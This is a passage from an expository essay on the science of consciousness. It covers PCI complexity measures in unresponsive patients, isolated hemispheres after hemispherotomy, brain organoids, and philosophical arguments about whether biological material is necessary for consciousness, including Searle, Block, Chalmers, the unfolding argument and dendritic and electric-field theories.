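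Casarotto and colleagues also tested 43 patients in a vegetative state, and 9 of them scored as high as people known to be conscious. These 9 may have experiences they can't express, or they may be false positives, and nobody can check by asking them. One reason to believe the score is that it did so well in people who could be asked, including some who had been unresponsive at the time. But a severely injured brain might produce a complex response for reasons that never arise in a healthy one.

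Other methods also suggest hidden consciousness, in up to 25% of behaviourally unresponsive patients according to *Covert consciousness*, by Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues. That figure includes patients with complex responses to a pulse, those with highly differentiated EEG, and those who change their brain activity on command, for example when a doctor asks them to imagine a movement. Following a command is more convincing evidence than a complexity score, but it requires hearing, language and attention, any of which a conscious patient may have lost.

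Until recently, researchers had combined TMS and EEG only in patients weeks or more past their injury. Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues (2026), in *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit*, tried it on a critically ill patient soon after the injury. Behavioural tests, scans and EEG tasks all pointed to a vegetative state, but the response to TMS contained possible signs of consciousness. This single case shows that the test is feasible at this stage but provides little evidence of its accuracy. BiotechHunter's *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness* lists an intensive-care trial that is recruiting 120 participants and should finish in 2029. The trial will compare the TMS results with the best evidence from repeated examinations, scans and EEG tasks. If those methods miss some conscious patients, the trial will count correct PCI results as mistakes.

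A 2026 study of Alzheimer's disease makes low scores harder to interpret. According to Technology Networks' *Brain Response to Magnetic Stimulation Could Be Used To Evaluate Alzheimer's*, a variant of PCI was lower in 28 people with the disease than in 27 healthy controls. All the patients were awake, and nobody doubts they were conscious. Their lower scores may reflect poorer memory and thinking, less consciousness overall, or the loss of cortical tissue. If consciousness has several dimensions, we can't tell from one number which explanation is right.

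### What PCI is a proxy for

PCI grew out of the ideas behind IIT, but it doesn't measure Φ. To calculate Φ, one would have to work out how much of a system's cause-and-effect power disappears when the system is divided into parts, for every possible division. PCI involves no such divisions and instead uses the cortex's response to one outside disturbance, recorded by electrodes that each pick up the activity of millions of neurons. Barrett and colleagues stress that all the measures computed so far on real brains are proxies for Φ, and that none of them even approximates it.

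The results therefore support the weaker claim that integration and differentiation go together with consciousness in human brains. Barrett and colleagues call this "weak IIT", in contrast to strong IIT, which identifies consciousness with IIT's quantities in every physical system. They add that global neuronal workspace theory can arguably explain the PCI results just as well. On that theory, only a brain that can ignite and broadcast information should respond to a pulse with widespread, varied activity. The timing also fits, since Casali and colleagues found that responses in conscious and unconscious states began to diverge about 100 milliseconds after the pulse, once signals had time to travel around loops in the cortex and thalamus. Recurrent processing theory could explain this too.

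PCI results are still strong evidence that living, responsive cortex is not sufficient for consciousness. In each of the unconscious conditions, the pulse produced a clear local response, so the neurons were working, but the activity that followed was less complex than in conscious people.

### A hemisphere cut off from the world

Sleep and anaesthesia affect the whole brain, but surgery for severe childhood epilepsy can leave one hemisphere connected to the body and the other alive but almost completely isolated. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the diseased cortex's connections to the opposite hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply, and in some cases it still receives signals about smells. Afterwards, the patient relies on the connected hemisphere and can report only what that hemisphere experiences.

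In 2020 Bayne, Seth and the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini asked whether isolated tissue of this kind might be an "island of awareness", conscious but unable to sense the world or act on it. Interviewed in Farrow's *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness* (2020), Massimini argues that such islands must exist. He imagines a conscious patient who can communicate only by faintly blinking one eye, and asks why cutting the last nerve fibre to the eyelid should end the patient's inner life.

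The argument is persuasive for that patient, whose brainstem and thalamus still act on the cortex, but it supports few conclusions about an isolated hemisphere, which has lost both.

Bayne, Seth and Massimini later joined Colombo and colleagues to look for signs of awareness in isolated hemispheres. They analysed hospital EEG recordings from ten children, aged 2 to 11 at the first recording. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large area at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child was recorded while awake, once in the year before surgery and once between 6 and 36 months after it. The team excluded stretches with epileptic activity.

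After surgery, slow activity increased in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. The spectral exponent measures how steeply the strength of brain activity falls as its frequency rises. It becomes more negative when slow activity dominates, and it distinguishes conscious from unconscious states fairly reliably. After surgery, it became more negative in the disconnected cortex of every child (p = 0.0001), while the opposite hemisphere showed no significant change.

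The team then compared these values with recordings from 44 healthy children who fell asleep during a daytime nap. The connected hemisphere's values matched those of wakefulness. The disconnected cortex fell between sleep stages N2 and N3, and in nine of the ten children its value lay outside the waking range. In effect, the disconnected part of the child's cortex looked deeply asleep while another part was awake, and it had looked that way for months or years.

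The slow waves are probably caused by the loss of signals from below the cortex. Both hemispheres lost their connections to each other, but only the one also cut off from the thalamus and brainstem developed slow waves. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* supports this explanation, reporting that split-brain surgery in adulthood doesn't by itself cause one-sided sleep. Slices of cortex in a dish also produce slow waves, so cortical tissue may generate them when it receives no outside input.

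The isolated cortex wasn't in normal sleep, though. It lacked spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeping child's. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, Seth objects to calling the state sleep, because a connected brain organises sleep carefully.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced, but they call this inference provisional. Slow waves and consciousness sometimes occur together. Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have very strong slow waves while awake and conscious, and some people who wake from N3 report dreams. The recordings also used only nineteen scalp electrodes, so they could have missed a small area with more wakeful activity. Activity in the diseased cortex was already somewhat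 slow before the operation.

There is also no direct way to check that the spectral exponent works in an isolated hemisphere, because nobody has ever obtained a report from one. Researchers validated the measure on people whose brains were connected and who could usually say, then or later, what they had experienced. But the slow waves in isolated hemispheres seem to resemble the small, local kind that predicts reports of *no* experience in sleepers, which makes the inference that experience is absent stronger than slow waves in general would.

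### Preserved networks in isolated hemispheres

Earlier brain scans had seemed to offer more support for islands of awareness. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) used functional MRI on two children after surgery. As expected, they found no signals passing between the hemispheres. But the isolated hemisphere unexpectedly kept its organised networks, the sets of regions whose activity rises and falls together, despite a low blood supply.

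Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people who had had the operation and 24 healthy controls. They looked for the default-mode network, which is most active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. Only eight of the isolated hemispheres had little enough damage in the relevant regions to be analysed. In those eight, activity in the network's regions still rose and fell together, as it does in healthy people. But there was significantly less of the usual opposition between this network and other areas, where one becomes more active as the other becomes less active. Other researchers have seen the same loss of opposition in anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness.

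Bauer and colleagues describe activity in the default mode network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. That it isn't sufficient is well supported, since the network can persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and even in coma. The claim that it is necessary is more doubtful, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences.

The scans and the EEG results are compatible because they reflect activity on different timescales. Bauer and colleagues analysed fluctuations in blood oxygen that take at least 12 seconds per cycle, while PCI measures events that end within a third of a second. The nerve fibres that still join regions could be enough to keep their slow rhythms synchronised, even if every faster exchange between them broke down. Both teams suggest next applying a magnetic pulse to the isolated hemisphere and measuring how complex the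 response is.

The isolated cortex is human tissue that grew inside a child's head, and it has stayed active for years with its blood supply and most of its internal wiring still in place. If it turns out to be unconscious, it will be a clearer example than sleep, and it will count against any view that living cortex with roughly the right local connections is enough for consciousness.

### Does awareness need a minimum of energy?

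Isolated hemispheres have low blood flow, so they may simply be short of energy. Studies of brain-injured patients provide some evidence that awareness requires a minimum level of energy. In 2016 Johan Stender and colleagues measured the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, in 131 patients with disorders of consciousness. They estimated that awareness requires at least 42% of the normal rate in the cortex. The rate of glucose use correctly indicated whether a patient was aware, or would soon recover awareness, in 94% of cases.

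Brain metabolism helps predict a patient's prospects, but a low rate doesn't show that patients are unaware because their neurons lack fuel. Neurons use much of their energy for signalling, so a cortex that signals less will also use less energy. Low metabolism could result from whatever removed consciousness, or it could reflect how much tissue has died.

Having enough energy doesn't guarantee consciousness either. Pierre Maquet and colleagues found in 1990 that the brain's glucose use falls in deep sleep to about 56% of its waking rate, which is still well above Stender's threshold. A convulsive seizure pushes energy use well above normal, yet the person is unconscious. A minimum supply of energy is probably one of several requirements for consciousness, because neurons can't keep up a complex exchange without it.

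### Brain organoids

Brain organoids are the other kind of isolated tissue that worries people. They are clusters of neurons and supporting cells, usually a few millimetres across, that researchers grow from stem cells to study development and disease. The neurons form synapses and fire, and over several months they begin to fire in coordinated bursts. In 2019 Cleber Trujillo and colleagues reported that cortical organoids developed rhythmic waves that shared some features with EEG recordings from premature babies. Neurons in a dish can also learn simple tasks.

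None of this is good evidence of experience. The resemblance to premature babies was limited to a few statistical features, such as the timing of bursts, and it isn't certain that very premature babies are conscious. Coordinated firing can also occur during unconsciousness, as in seizures and slow waves.

One argument against organoid consciousness is that a typical organoid has a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons and no layered cortex of adult quality. Another is that it has never had a body or senses. Colombo and colleagues observe that the second argument doesn't apply to an isolated hemisphere, which developed as part of a person. If even a hemisphere seems to be unconscious once it loses its input from the thalamus and brainstem, an organoid that never had such input seems an even weaker candidate.

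Some of these gaps are narrowing. In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's team at Stanford joined four organoids that modelled sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex. When the team stimulated the sensory organoid, a signal travelled along the chain to the cortical one. This reproduces the route that carries information about pain, but a signal can travel that route without the feeling of pain, as it can in a person under anaesthesia. The experiment still weakens any argument that relies on organoids having no thalamus or no input. The argument that they lack complex, sustained activity holds up better, though it too could fail as the technology improves.

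Most scientists think that organoids aren't close to consciousness yet, according to Scientific American. Seth told Farrow that he agrees about current organoids, but that even a tiny chance of creating "farms" of things that can suffer deserves attention before it seems plausible. That is a reason to look for a test now, and PCI is an obvious one to start with, because it doesn't depend on behaviour and researchers can stimulate an organoid and record its response directly. But researchers set the cut-off of 0.31 using a standard arrangement of electrodes on people who could later say what they had experienced. If an organoid scored 0.4, its response would be unusually complex for its size, but nobody could yet say whether it felt anything.

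## Could the material that brains are made of matter in itself?

Deep sleep and anaesthesia are strong evidence that living, active neural tissue isn't enough for consciousness. The tissue might still be necessary, and if it is, a machine could do everything a brain does without being conscious. Nobody has built such a machine, so the arguments about it rely mostly on thought experiments.

### Searle's causal powers

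In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also just manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He thought the same about consciousness.

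Searle argued that a program lacks the brain's causal powers, the physical and chemical workings by which the brain produces a mind. He allowed that another material might have equivalent powers, but he thought running the right program wouldn't guarantee them. He never identified these powers, so we can't use his claim to determine which other materials have them.

Many functionalists answer that the man in the room is only one component, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, and so contain the whole system, without understanding Chinese. Neither side has persuaded the other.

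### Simulating a process and producing it

A popular variant of Searle's comparison with digestion is that a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. The physicist Sean Carroll, interviewing Ned Block in January 2026, objected that an accurately simulated person in the storm would say they were getting wet. Block agreed that "simulation" was the wrong word. His question is whether hardware that really carries out the brain's computations must also have the brain's experiences.

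Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, separate four relations that the storm example runs together:

- **Simulation:** an observer interprets a machine's states as standing for the states of something else, such as air pressure.
- **Implementation:** the machine's physical states change as the computation requires, for every input the computation covers and not just in one recorded run.
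- **Realisation:** the machine implements the computation, and the states involved are real divisions within the machine that affect what it does, not groupings that an observer chose.
- **Duplication:** the machine also copies the original's physical make-up.

The storm example shows that simulating something isn't the same as duplicating it. Whether carrying out the matching computations is enough to duplicate a process depends on the process. A machine that carries out the steps of addition really adds. But as Block pointed out to Carroll, a machine could carry out computations that match a liquid's freezing without anything freezing. Block thinks there is a good case that reasoning is like addition, but that nobody knows whether consciousness is like addition or freezing.

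Kanai and Ma conclude that calling something a simulation doesn't show that it isn't conscious, and that a sceptic has to say which relevant structure it lacks. They also conclude that if consciousness depends only on a system's internal causal organisation, anything with that organisation is conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness is like freezing will deny that it depends only on this organisation, so the comparison with storms illustrates the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

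### Block's roles and realisers

Block's 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* makes the disagreement more precise by distinguishing a role from its realiser, the mechanism that plays the role. Glass and cast iron are both fragile, meaning they break when struck, but glass is fragile because of its disordered molecular structure and cast iron because of tiny cracks. Similarly, electronic circuits, relays and gears can all add two numbers.

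Computational functionalists think that consciousness depends only on the role, while Block thinks it may also depend on the realiser, meaning whatever fills that role, perhaps the brain's electrochemical process. Studying humans can't show who is right, because every human brain fills the role with the same kind of mechanism, so whatever we learn about human consciousness fits both hypotheses. To judge anything else, we have to extrapolate from ourselves. If roles are what matter, a sophisticated computer may be a better candidate for consciousness than an insect, but if realisers matter, the insect is the better candidate, because its neurons work much as ours do. Block gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%.

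Even odds are a reasonable response to having no evidence either way, but functionalists think that other considerations favour their view. Their view is simpler, they argue, because it needs only a role, while Block's may need a role and a special mechanism. They also argue that the distinction between a role and its realiser may be less clear than it looks. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, a functionalist's reply to Block, points out that a realiser also fills a causal role, only at a lower level. For example, a synapse realises part of a computation, but we can also describe it by what it does. The question is then which level of function matters. Block's answer is that if we keep going down, we eventually reach something that isn't computation, unless the whole universe is made of information.

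Some biological naturalists reject the distinction for the opposite reason. A keynote abstract from the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, ESPP (2026), argues that in living, conscious beings, roles and realisers are too closely bound together to separate. If so, it makes no sense to ask which matters. But this would need to be true of the particular roles involved in consciousness. Many biological roles can be separated from their usual realisers, as when a mechanical valve does the job of a heart valve.

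### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers's replacement argument is meant to show that only the functional role of a brain's components matters for consciousness. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends a principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. It must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, but it leaves out what the components are made of.

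"Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. The fading qualia argument uses the series of cases in which chips take over from a person's neurons one at a time, without changing the organisation:

1. Suppose that the silicon duplicate at the end of the series has no experience. Then experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
2. It is implausible that experience vanishes at a single step. If it did, swapping one neuron for a chip and back again would switch a whole field of vivid experience off and on, and no known fundamental law has a jump like that.
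3. It is also implausible that experience fades. Halfway along, a man whom Chalmers calls Joe would see dull pink while sincerely reporting bright red. Joe would be conscious and rational, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.
4. So the supposition is probably false, and the duplicate is conscious.

This doesn't show that the duplicate's experiences are *like* the person's, since it might see blue where the person sees red. The dancing qualia argument is meant to rule that out. If their experiences did differ that much, two systems somewhere in the series would have noticeably different experiences despite differing in no more than a tenth of their parts. Suppose the person's head also contained the chips that make up this difference, next to the neurons that do the same job, with a switch to select which circuit is connected. Each flip of the switch would change how the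 apple in front of the person looks to them, from red to blue or back. But the person's organisation would stay the same, so they couldn't notice the change, even while paying full attention.

Chalmers keeps the replaced part small because changing half of a brain at once might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. He originally thought the dancing argument was stronger, but Mogensen notes that Chalmers now prefers the fading one. He offers both as plausibility arguments, not proofs. They also concern the laws of nature in our world, so he can accept that an unconscious duplicate is logically possible.

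### Does the replacement argument assume its conclusion?

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, objects that the chips guarantee the same reports whether or not experience continues, so the finished duplicate's insistence that it is conscious is no evidence that it is. This is correct, but Chalmers's argument relies on the claim that someone conscious and rational, like Joe, couldn't be so badly mistaken, not on believing the duplicate.

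Chalmers says that nothing is wrong with Joe's reasoning, because his organisation is the same as a healthy person's. Block replied in 2023 that this begs the question. If experience depends on neurons, Joe's introspection is going wrong, and it is natural to call that a malfunction even though his organisation is normal. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers's argument needs a firmer basis here, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone found one.

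Some real people are also badly mistaken about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome have gone blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that the illness impairs their ability to form beliefs, while Joe's ability is intact. The difference is relevant, but it relies on the same idea of a healthy mind that Block disputes.

Searle had suggested another possibility in 1992. As chips replaced your neurons, you might realise that you were going blind and try to say so, but hear yourself say that you see a red object. You would be right about your experience but unable to report it. Chalmers replies that your horror would have to correspond to something in the brain. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when you were calmly watching a basketball game, so the new thoughts have nowhere to occur. This seems to be a good answer to Searle, unless thoughts can change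 independently of the brain's workings.

Mogensen's own response avoids both fading and sudden disappearance. Suppose a sculptor gradually replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, preserving the statue's shape. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, if an experience is a pattern of activity in a brain, it may be indeterminate partway through the replacement of Joe's neurons whether he still has his original vivid experience. But he never has a duller one, so he is never definitely conscious and wrong about what he sees.

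This response assumes that consciousness has borderline cases, which many philosophers find hard to imagine. It also assumes that experience depends on the whole pattern of brain activity. Otherwise, replacing only the neurons for vision would leave someone who definitely heard the crowd but saw nothing, and who didn't notice. Chalmers can still say that organisational invariance explains the same cases more simply. But the replacement argument gives someone who already accepts both of Mogensen's assumptions little reason to think that material is irrelevant.

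### Are exact replacements possible?

The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that a neuron's effects depend on so many physical details, including small differences in timing and slow changes inside the cell, that probably only another neuron could reproduce them all. Schwitzgebel agrees that this undermines the argument.

Chalmers anticipated a version of this objection. Under his principle of organisational invariance, *if* two systems have the same organisation, they have the same experiences. If no silicon system can have a brain's organisation, the principle could still be true, but we couldn't use it to draw conclusions about the silicon systems that are possible. The objection therefore makes the principle much less useful for deciding whether material matters in practice.

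A functionalist can add that a replacement needn't copy everything a neuron does. The molecules in our brains change constantly, and nobody thinks our colour experiences change with them. Chalmers argues that if experience depended on details that make no functional difference, our qualia might be changing all the time without our noticing. Most people would reject that, which suggests that some details don't matter. But it doesn't show that a chip would preserve the details that do. The everyday changes all occur within living neurons, and a biological naturalist can say that experience depends on something that survives them, such as the electrochemical process, which a chip would remove.

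Both sides could therefore accept organisational invariance and still disagree about ordinary computers. Godfrey-Smith (2023) thinks that nervous systems are special and that even a machine with fly-like consciousness would need different hardware from today's computers. Someone with that view can accept that a perfect silicon duplicate would be conscious but deny that one will exist.

### The unfolding argument

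Replacing neurons changes a brain's material but keeps its organisation. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) instead considers changing a system's organisation while its behaviour stays the same. It challenges theories, such as IIT and recurrent processing theory, that identify consciousness with how a system's parts affect one another.

A feed-forward network can match the outputs of any recurrent network as closely as one likes, though it often needs many more neurons. One way to build it for a task of limited length is to make a copy of the recurrent network for each moment. A signal that would have looped back to a neuron then travels forward to that neuron's counterpart in the next copy. The argument is:

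1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that are based on what people report about their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feed-forward system that responds to every input in the same way.
3. Two such systems give the same results in every experiment, unless the experimenter looks at their internal activity.
4. Internal activity can't serve as an independent sign of consciousness, because how it relates to consciousness is what the science is trying to discover.
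5. So no experiment can show that one system is conscious and the other isn't.

Stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse doesn't help, because the pulse is just another input. In the 2014 version of IIT, Φ is zero for every feed-forward network, so the unfolded system isn't conscious, yet it makes the same reports as the original. If we believe those reports, IIT is false. Doerig and colleagues say our only reason for disbelieving them is IIT itself, and that the theory can never fail a test if we reject reports on that basis.

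According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), defenders of IIT reply that it is fair to treat a human differently from a black box because we know something about how a human is built. This is how science usually proceeds. Researchers could establish a theory using people, whose reports nearly everyone trusts, and then apply it to systems whose reports are in doubt. Critics of the unfolding argument have also shown mathematically that its premises would count against almost every theory of consciousness, which suggests that its ban on using brain activity is too strict.

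*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) answers that IIT makes consciousness irrelevant to what anyone says about it. We would then have no reason to trust reports of experience, even though IIT's axioms are based on them. A supporter of IIT can reply that in a human brain, the structure that constitutes the experience also causes the report. A different structure could have caused the same report, but that doesn't show that the actual one had no effect.

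The unfolding argument is also awkward for some functionalists. Block imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of up to an hour. It would converse as well as a person, but only by looking up answers, and Block thinks it clearly wouldn't be conscious. Anyone who agrees must accept that internal organisation matters as well as behaviour. Kanai and Ma now accept this, although their theory used to treat a lookup table and an unfolded network as equivalent to the original system. They have since added the system's internal mechanisms to the definition. Chalmers's principle doesn't imply that an unfolded network is conscious either, because unfolding changes the functional organisation.

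### If material made no difference to behaviour

In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) apply similar reasoning to living material. They divide biological naturalism into two types. According to Type A, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does, but only the brain would be conscious. According to Type B, biology matters because it allows a kind of information processing that non-biological systems can't achieve.

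To test Type A, they imagine surgeons replacing part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that does the same processing. Type A implies that the patient's experience has changed or disappeared. But the patient behaves exactly as before and still claims to be conscious, so no experiment based on reports could reveal the difference. Type A is harder to test than IIT because supporters of Type A grant that the chip processes information in the same way as the tissue it replaces.

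In 2021 researchers reported implanting electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then said they saw simple visual patterns. Everyone took this as evidence that the implant had produced experiences. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that, on Type A, the patient might have reported the patterns without experiencing them, and we could never find out. The example is less clear than they suggest, since the electrodes only stimulated living neurons and didn't replace them. The worry would be more serious with an implant that did the processing itself.

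Type B can be tested, but its supporters have to show both that a feature is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence that any feature meets both conditions. They also point out that Type B is compatible with computational functionalism, because the right computations could be enough for consciousness even if only living things could carry them out.

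Block's hypothesis is Type B if the electrochemical mechanism changes how the brain processes information, and Type A if the mechanism matters only for experience. If it is Type A, no experiment could change the even odds he gives it.

Klatzmann and Doerig accept that Type A could still be true, but object that nobody could gather evidence for it. Nobody could gather evidence for the opposite claim either, that the patient with the chip is still fully conscious, since the patient would say so either way. Their argument therefore gives scientists a reason to work on other hypotheses, but little reason to think that Type A is false.

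Scientists sometimes accept claims they can't test directly. Physicists base their views about the inside of a black hole on a theory that has passed tests elsewhere. We might come to trust a theory that tied consciousness to a biological process in the same way, if it correctly predicted when people are conscious. But a rival theory could tie consciousness to what the process *does* and make all the same predictions about people. We would then have to choose between them based on simplicity and our other beliefs about consciousness.

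One such belief is that consciousness does something for us. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel imagines two systems that learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well, only one of which is conscious. If such a pair could exist, consciousness isn't needed for any of those abilities. That is possible, but he thinks anyone who claims it needs to argue for it. This seems a better objection to Type A than untestability, because it gives a reason to doubt that the view is true.

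### Would it be a coincidence if only our material worked?

Schwitzgebel, with Jeremy Pober, developed a Copernican argument that consciousness probably doesn't require the fine details of our neurobiology. Copernicus denied that the Earth has a special place in the cosmos, and Schwitzgebel thinks we should be equally reluctant to suppose that we are specially favoured with consciousness. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so complex life has probably evolved elsewhere. Some of it may communicate, cooperate and plan as well as we do, using bodies that don't share those details. It would be suspiciously lucky if we were conscious and none of these aliens were.

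The argument assumes that such aliens exist. Most astrobiologists think complex alien life is likely, but nobody has confirmed it. The argument also assumes that these aliens differ from us in the relevant way, but evolution might produce something like neurons wherever it produces intelligence, as it has produced eyes several times on Earth. In that case, a requirement for neurons wouldn't make us special. Schwitzgebel accepts both this possibility and the possibility that species without the shared feature behave intelligently but have no experience.

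The appeal to luck has another weakness. Only conscious beings can wonder why they are conscious. If only one intelligent species in a thousand had the right material, every species that felt surprised at its luck would belong to that small group, so our being conscious is not a coincidence that needs explaining. The remaining argument is that species with similar abilities probably have similar inner lives. This is plausible, but it already gives more weight to what a system does than to what it is made of, and a committed biological naturalist may not agree.

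Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only narrow requirements, such as a need for our particular neurotransmitters. The aliens are all presumably alive, so their consciousness would be no evidence against Seth's view, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, that consciousness is tied to being a living organism. Schwitzgebel argues that once we accept that consciousness can occur in several materials, anyone who excludes another one has to explain why. To exclude computer chips, they would have to name something that conscious organisms share, that chips lack, and that makes a difference to experience. He doesn't claim that the argument proves silicon chips can be conscious.

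## What do living neurons do that other networks do not?

Researchers have suggested several things that living neurons do and computer chips might not, including the way a neuron's branches combine signals, the electric fields around neurons, quantum effects inside them, and the work that every cell does to stay alive. Each candidate has to meet Klatzmann and Doerig's two conditions, that it is unique to living things and that consciousness would disappear without it.

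Any feature that the waking cortex shares with the cerebellum, or with the cortex in dreamless sleep, could be necessary for a person's experience but can't be sufficient. This is a problem for several of the proposals.

### Two streams of input in one neuron

In the simplest models, a neuron adds up all its inputs and spikes if the total is high enough. *Apical amplification* (Marvan, Polák and colleagues, 2021) describes pyramidal neurons in layer 5, deep in the cortex, which add up their inputs in two separate places.

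Neurons receive most of their signals through branches called dendrites. A pyramidal neuron's basal dendrites, near the cell body, mostly receive information from the senses, such as the presence of an edge at a certain place. Its apical dendrites form a tuft at the top of a long trunk, close to the surface of the cortex. They receive information about context, including the person's goals, expectations and emotions. According to *Apical integration theory provides a neural basis for understanding disorganization and consciousness*, 90% of the input to the top layer of the cortex comes from distant parts of the cortex.

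The two streams interact in three steps:

1. Basal input makes the cell body spike, and the spike also travels back up the trunk.
2. If the tuft receives excitation within about 30 milliseconds of the basal input, the returning spike makes it easier to trigger a calcium spike, a longer electrical event near the top of the trunk.
3. The calcium spike travels down to the cell body, where it turns the single spike into a burst of two to four spikes within about 20 milliseconds.

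A burst affects other neurons more strongly than a single spike. Input to the tuft usually has little effect by itself, so it works like a volume control. Roughly, if b is the basal input and a is the apical input,

output = f(b) × (1 + g(a))

where g(a) is positive when the context excites the tuft and negative when it inhibits it. If f(b) is zero, the output is zero whatever the context. The cell also combines all its contextual inputs into a single value, so its bursts still carry information about the edge and not about the goal or mood that made the edge important.

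Marvan and colleagues propose that we become conscious of something only when this mechanism amplifies the activity that represents it. They point out that a picture people don't consciously see can activate the same sensory areas as one they do see, only more weakly. They also cite an experiment in which mice learned to lick for water when a whisker was moved slightly. The mice detected the movement more often when their apical dendrites had more calcium activity, and boosting or blocking that activity changed how strong the movement had to be for them to respond. This shows that the dendrites affect detection, but not necessarily consciousness, because the mice might have licked without feeling the movement, just as people respond to many things without being aware of them.

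*General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, from the Einstein Center for Neurosciences Berlin, summarises a 2020 study in which Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum used light to excite the far ends of apical dendrites in mice. This made the cell bodies spike strongly when the mice were awake, but not under any of three anaesthetics. Switching off part of the thalamus or blocking certain receptors for the chemical messengers glutamate and acetylcholine had the same effect as the drugs.

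This could explain how a patient's cortex keeps responding to sounds during an operation the patient doesn't experience. Signals from the senses still arrive at the basal dendrites, but feedback to the tuft no longer affects what the cell does. *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep* describes similar decoupling in sleep and suggests it is one reason integration falls.

Ketamine is a problem for this explanation. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* lists it, with isoflurane and urethane, among the drugs that decouple the dendrites from the cell body. Yet people who are unresponsive on ketamine often report vivid experiences afterwards. Calling these experiences dreams doesn't easily solve the problem, because Marvan and colleagues attribute dreams to apical input that is strong enough by itself to make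 the cell fire, which also requires the tuft to affect the cell body.

Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, notes that deeper ketamine anaesthesia makes brain activity slower and less complex, so the drug may decouple dendrites only at doses that also remove experience. Very high-resolution brain scans could test this in humans if, as Marvan and colleagues hope, they can separate apical activity from activity at the cell body.

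In *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) found that different anaesthetics also made these neurons fire in step with one another, but had no consistent synchronising effect on any other type of cortical cell. This strengthens the case that layer 5 neurons are important, but does not show whether consciousness fades because their dendrites decouple or because their activity becomes too uniform.

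Even if dendritic integration is essential to consciousness in humans, it probably isn't unique to living tissue. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that nobody has shown a machine couldn't reproduce its relevant part, and a programmer could write the equation above in one line. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* presents the mechanism as a possible cellular basis for global workspace theory and recurrent processing theory. On that reading, dendrites matter because they let feedback influence a neuron's output, and any other device that did this would work as well.

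### Electric fields

When ions cross a neuron's membrane, they change the voltage in the fluid outside. One neuron's effect is tiny, but the effects of many neurons add up when they are active in step and mostly cancel when they are out of step. EEG detects the total from outside the skull.

The resulting field also slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of the neurons within it, so a neuron already close to spiking may spike a little earlier or later. Neurons can therefore influence one another without a synapse, which neuroscientists call ephaptic coupling.

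In *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, McFadden locates consciousness in this field to explain how information scattered among billions of neurons comes together in one experience. Each neuron has only a small part of the information, but the field combines the contributions of many neurons throughout the brain. McFadden proposes that information becomes conscious when it enters the field, and that the field then influences the neurons that produce willed actions. Susan Pockett, who developed a similar theory at about the same time, thinks the field is conscious but has no effect on behaviour.

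McFadden's version requires the field to be strong enough to affect neurons. He estimates that it must change the voltage across a membrane by at least 13 microvolts to stand out from random thermal fluctuations. He notes that electrodes in the brain usually record potentials of 1 to 1,000 microvolts, but the comparison is rough because those electrodes don't measure the voltage across a single membrane. Experiments with artificial fields are better evidence, and McFadden reports that fields about as strong as the brain's own influence when neurons fire.

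But many things that aren't conscious, such as the brain's temperature, also influence when neurons fire. The field theory also has trouble explaining seizures, which produce a strong field while the person is unconscious. McFadden can reply that a conscious field must contain information complex enough to encode thoughts, and that the field during a seizure contains very little because it rises and falls everywhere at once. But this makes complexity the important factor, and theories that locate consciousness in the neurons can explain seizures the same way.

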